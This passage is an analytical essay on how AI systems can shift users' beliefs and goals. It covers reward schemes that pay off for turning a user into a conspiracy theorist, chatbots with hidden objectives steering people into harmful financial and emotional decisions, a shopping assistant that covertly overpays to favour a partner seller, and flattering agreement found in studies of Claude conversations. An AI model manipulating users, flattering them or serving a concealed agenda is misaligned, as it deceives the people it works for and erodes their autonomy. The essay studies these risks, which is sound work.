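In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see them, but if he came to believe them he would want to see more. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur loses 100 points the first time it shows him a conspiracy theory and gains 100 each time after that. Over *H* steps it earns

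−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

If doing nothing earns zero reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns more as soon as the system plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a wider class of cases, in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

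Making the system short-sighted does not reliably prevent this. Clickbait gets attention immediately and reduces trust only later, so a system that looks only one step ahead would choose it.

We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same scores can make the change look desirable. Their *θ* covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a president who learns that the airfields are vulnerable and one who starts to want victory for its own sake would both have a new *θ*. The model therefore needs a further distinction to separate teaching a leader something from changing what the leader ultimately wants.

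### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring a system whose user can change, and found a flaw in each.

| Method | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in old goals |
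| Natural shifts | The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the user do better than that |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, with influence on goals forbidden | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | The user's about the next step only | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of goals that the designers think correct | Somebody has to choose those goals |
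| Unambiguous desirability | Every goal the user could come to hold | May allow only inaction |

Final reward is like judging a general by whether the president now agrees, while initial reward is like judging the general by the president's earlier goals. Carroll and colleagues show that even initial reward does not always protect a user from influence. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because its score still depends on his original ambition.

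The last method in the table allows a system to influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every goal the person might hold. Changing the goal in the earlier example fails this test because it scores 2 under the old goal, while doing nothing scores 6. If it scored 7 under the old goal and also scored higher than doing nothing under the new one, the assistant could change the goal. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the test.

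Later work has moved away from looking for one correct score. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose regulating how AI systems affect people's preferences over time. They divide preferences into short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and values, which makes it easier to say what a system has changed. They want people's values to develop in ways those people endorse on reflection, not through manipulation. This is close to the standard of a fair process for presidential advisers, and it has a similar difficulty, because someone must still decide what counts as manipulation.

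### An assistant that holds its user back

An assistant can also harm people by keeping their goals the same. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model an assistant that learns a user's values and pulls the user back towards what it has learned. At each step, the assistant's estimate of the user's values moves a fraction *λ* of the way towards the user's current values, *V*. The assistant pulls *V* a fraction *α* of the way towards that estimate, and experience pulls *V* a fraction *w* of the way towards *E*, the values that best suit current circumstances.

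Suppose that circumstances change at a steady rate, *v*. Leaving out the influence of other people and random exploration, these rules imply that the user eventually trails behind by

*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *α*/*λ*).

With *v* = 1 and *w* = 0.5, a user without an assistant has a lag of 2. An assistant with *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.1 increases the lag to 6. If the assistant learns faster, with *λ* = 0.4, the lag falls to 3.

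The user may not notice the lag, because in the model people's use of an assistant depends on how closely it agrees with them. They may go on trusting it while both fall out of touch with the world. Intelligence directors who confirmed what presidents already believed could keep the presidents' trust in much the same way. However, Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants pull people towards their past values, and use simulations to explore what would follow if that were true.

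### Experiments on opinions and decisions

Language models can change people's opinions, as three experiments summarised by Tomašev and colleagues show. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to write with opinionated language models, and the writers' views on policy shifted. Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 basic demographic information about the people it was trying to persuade, and it was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 per cent of the time. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they held by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

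*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, which found that persuasiveness varied widely between studies. These figures therefore do not measure a general power to persuade.

Costello's participants changed a belief about facts, but what they wanted may not have changed. Few people would say the model wronged them by weakening their belief in a conspiracy. The policy views in Jakesch's experiment are harder to classify, because people can change their minds about a policy after learning about its effects or after coming to care about different things. None of the three results, as summarised, shows which of these explanations is right.

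Other experiments gave the model a hidden aim. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes work by Sabour and colleagues, who found that chatbots with hidden objectives could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without being told which tactics to use. It also cites evidence that hidden incentives can measurably change people's beliefs in the short term during ordinary requests for advice. Such changes are easier to measure than lasting changes in goals, and they may disappear after the conversation.

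A company could also give its assistant a hidden aim. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 from another seller, because the company that runs the assistant has a deal with that seller. The assistant has followed the instruction, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, whereas software cannot. Any penalty would have to fall on the people or company behind the software. The conflict of interest resembles that of the Joint Chiefs, who advised the president while leading services that wanted money.

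Over time, a system might change the user's wishes to suit the company. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", because the system then appears to serve wishes it helped create. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

### What happened in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of everyday advice is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and two other institutions. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for those that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values.

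They illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might give this person the false belief that the forest is only scrubland. It might instead change the person's values by pressing them into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or the person might still value the forest but submit a comment, drafted by the assistant, that does not say so. The last case is like a president signing an order without coming to agree with it.

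One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. The filter kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations that showed a moderate or severe problem.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

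These figures measure what might happen to a user. The researchers also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They detected no case of a user adopting a value judgement that was not their own.

That last result is weak evidence that Claude leaves people's values alone. The method could detect a change in a user's values only if the user recognised it as harmful and said so in the same conversation. A user who has sincerely adopted a new value has nothing to regret, just like a president whom a general has persuaded. The researchers warn that their count is probably too low, because some users don't recognise the harm and others who regret following advice may not return to say so.

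### Flattery and disagreement

Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so through flattery and rarely by inventing facts. In some conversations it agreed with users who said they were the targets of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. These users usually asked Claude to agree and then built on its answer. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to conversations in general.

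Those ratings can affect how later models behave. Developers commonly train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then reward the assistant for answers that score well. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final-reward method, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to disempower the user.

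People do not always prefer to hear that they are right. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to choose between three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. They had first measured each person's values with a questionnaire. One adviser recommended the decision that fitted the person's values but justified it by appealing to a competing value. Another appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite decision. The third matched the person's values in both its decision and its reasons.

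For example, someone who puts family first might have to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. An adviser could recommend the promotion because the extra money would help care for the children. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked this kind of adviser 40 per cent of the time, 10 percentage points more often than one that matched only their decision and 8 points more often than one that matched both their decision and their values.

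Their preference weakened when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks. They also became less willing to use any adviser as it gained freedom. They rejected all three in 12 per cent of choices about which to consult, but in 38 per cent of those about which should act for them.

The adviser that shared only a participant's reasons accepted that family came first but disputed how best to serve that value. Killian's scientists similarly accepted Eisenhower's wish for security and argued that a test halt would serve it. People may therefore welcome disagreement about means from an adviser who seems to share their ends. However, Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which decision each participant favoured, and they supplied the dilemmas themselves. People who ask Claude about their own relationships may want reassurance more than these participants did.

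### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how their models may influence people. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Under the constitution, honesty matters even more for Claude than for a person, because "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Honesty here includes being "non-deceptive" and "non-manipulative". According to Lawfare, the constitution also calls for Claude to present balanced perspectives rather than advocate.

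OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. An earlier version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, told models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of the first as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" and summarises the second as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

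OpenAI includes agency as a separate value, which goes beyond simple intent alignment, as Mitelut and colleagues had urged. The two values can still conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore this and order fast food. The assistant must then choose between respecting her earlier goal and respecting her present choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what a model should do in difficult cases.

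Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, reports that OpenAI also admits its current models do not always follow its rules, and that it is looking for new ways to train them.

Telling a model not to advocate would have limited effect, because an adviser can also influence a leader by choosing which questions to investigate. A ban on manipulation covers more but is harder to check. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which users saw some manipulative chatbot behaviour as ordinary help.

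### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that if whole societies came to rely on AI, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tried to take power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to work, create and govern. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want. Politicians might still sign the laws, but AI systems would increasingly advise them on which laws to pass and how to write them.

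In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a leader who gets everything he orders may still have lost some control, even without a takeover, if he can no longer set or revise his own goals. They also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the main counter-argument. If developers solve alignment, leaders will have truthful and extremely capable assistants that can warn them when they are heading for disaster. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to coordinate. The essay therefore argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of those governments and companies would lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned.

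The author accepts that most people could lose power to a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to aligned systems. The figure is a personal impression from an essay he describes as rough notes. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

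Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that leaders can keep formal authority after losing real authority. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government raises or spends the money. Similarly, government AI systems might serve the state as an institution while ministers approve whatever the systems propose. If the systems instead served a president personally, they would give one person far more power than the office now carries.

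The comparison with kings is imperfect because British monarchs lost their power partly by force, not only through gradual changes in administration. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and drove out James II. Later kings gave up power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to those who resisted. Nuclear planning offers an example without force. Eisenhower kept full legal authority over the first SIOP, but SAC's earlier plans had shaped the guidance he gave it.

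Eisenhower's case also suggests that a warning may not be enough. Kistiakowsky had warned him about overkill, but Eisenhower let the plan go ahead. Obama, too, knew he was giving way. A truthful AI adviser would be more useful to a leader who did not understand the danger than to one who understood it but thought acting would be too politically damaging.

Leaders would also have to want truthful advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents, as a more convincing version of the argument, a scenario in which companies sell assistants that flatter people and most buyers dismiss the warnings of more truthful ones. The high ratings for risky conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study make this scenario somewhat more plausible. But users risk nothing by giving a thumbs-up, and a head of government has much more to lose from bad advice than a typical user.

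How much control people hand over to AI systems also matters. An AI system might govern a society or only complete a task, such as driving a car. Advising falls between the two, since an adviser who writes a leader's options can affect what the government does without governing.

### Generals and language models

Like the presidents who consulted nuclear planners, leaders who consult AI systems often cannot check the answers themselves, and they may ask for options before they know what they want. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that members of Britain's House of Commons already appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches, a task that involves deciding what to argue for as well as how to say it.

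Rival advice may be harder to find, because one model can advise millions of people. Lyndon Johnson could turn from the Joint Chiefs to the commandant of the Marine Corps, who had a different plan. If a president, the budget office and the opposition in Congress all consulted the same model, they might receive the same mistake. Suppose that five human reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing an error. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is

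0.3⁵ = 0.00243,

or about one in 400. If all five rely on one model that has a 30 per cent chance of missing it, the chance is still 30 per cent. Using models from different companies would help, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Researchers can give an AI adviser the same evidence many times and change one detail, such as the order of the options or what it knows about the leader's opinions, which they could never do with a general. Latham had to compare intelligence estimates from different presidencies, and those presidencies also differed in other ways. A researcher could give a language model the same description of Soviet forces, once on behalf of a hawk and once on behalf of a dove, and compare the two estimates.

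Such a test shows how the advice would have changed, but not what the leader would have decided, because no one can rerun a president's decision with different advice. Researchers can get closer with ordinary users by randomly giving them different versions of the advice and later asking what they believe and what they want. They would need to keep asking both questions for months to tell a new belief from a new goal.

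Outsiders may not be able to run these tests on the conversations that matter most. Sharma and colleagues could study real use of Claude because two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and their methods kept individual conversations private. To replay the advice a government received, an investigator would need the same version of the model, the full conversation and anything the model had stored about the user. The company and the government would both have to keep those records and agree to share them.
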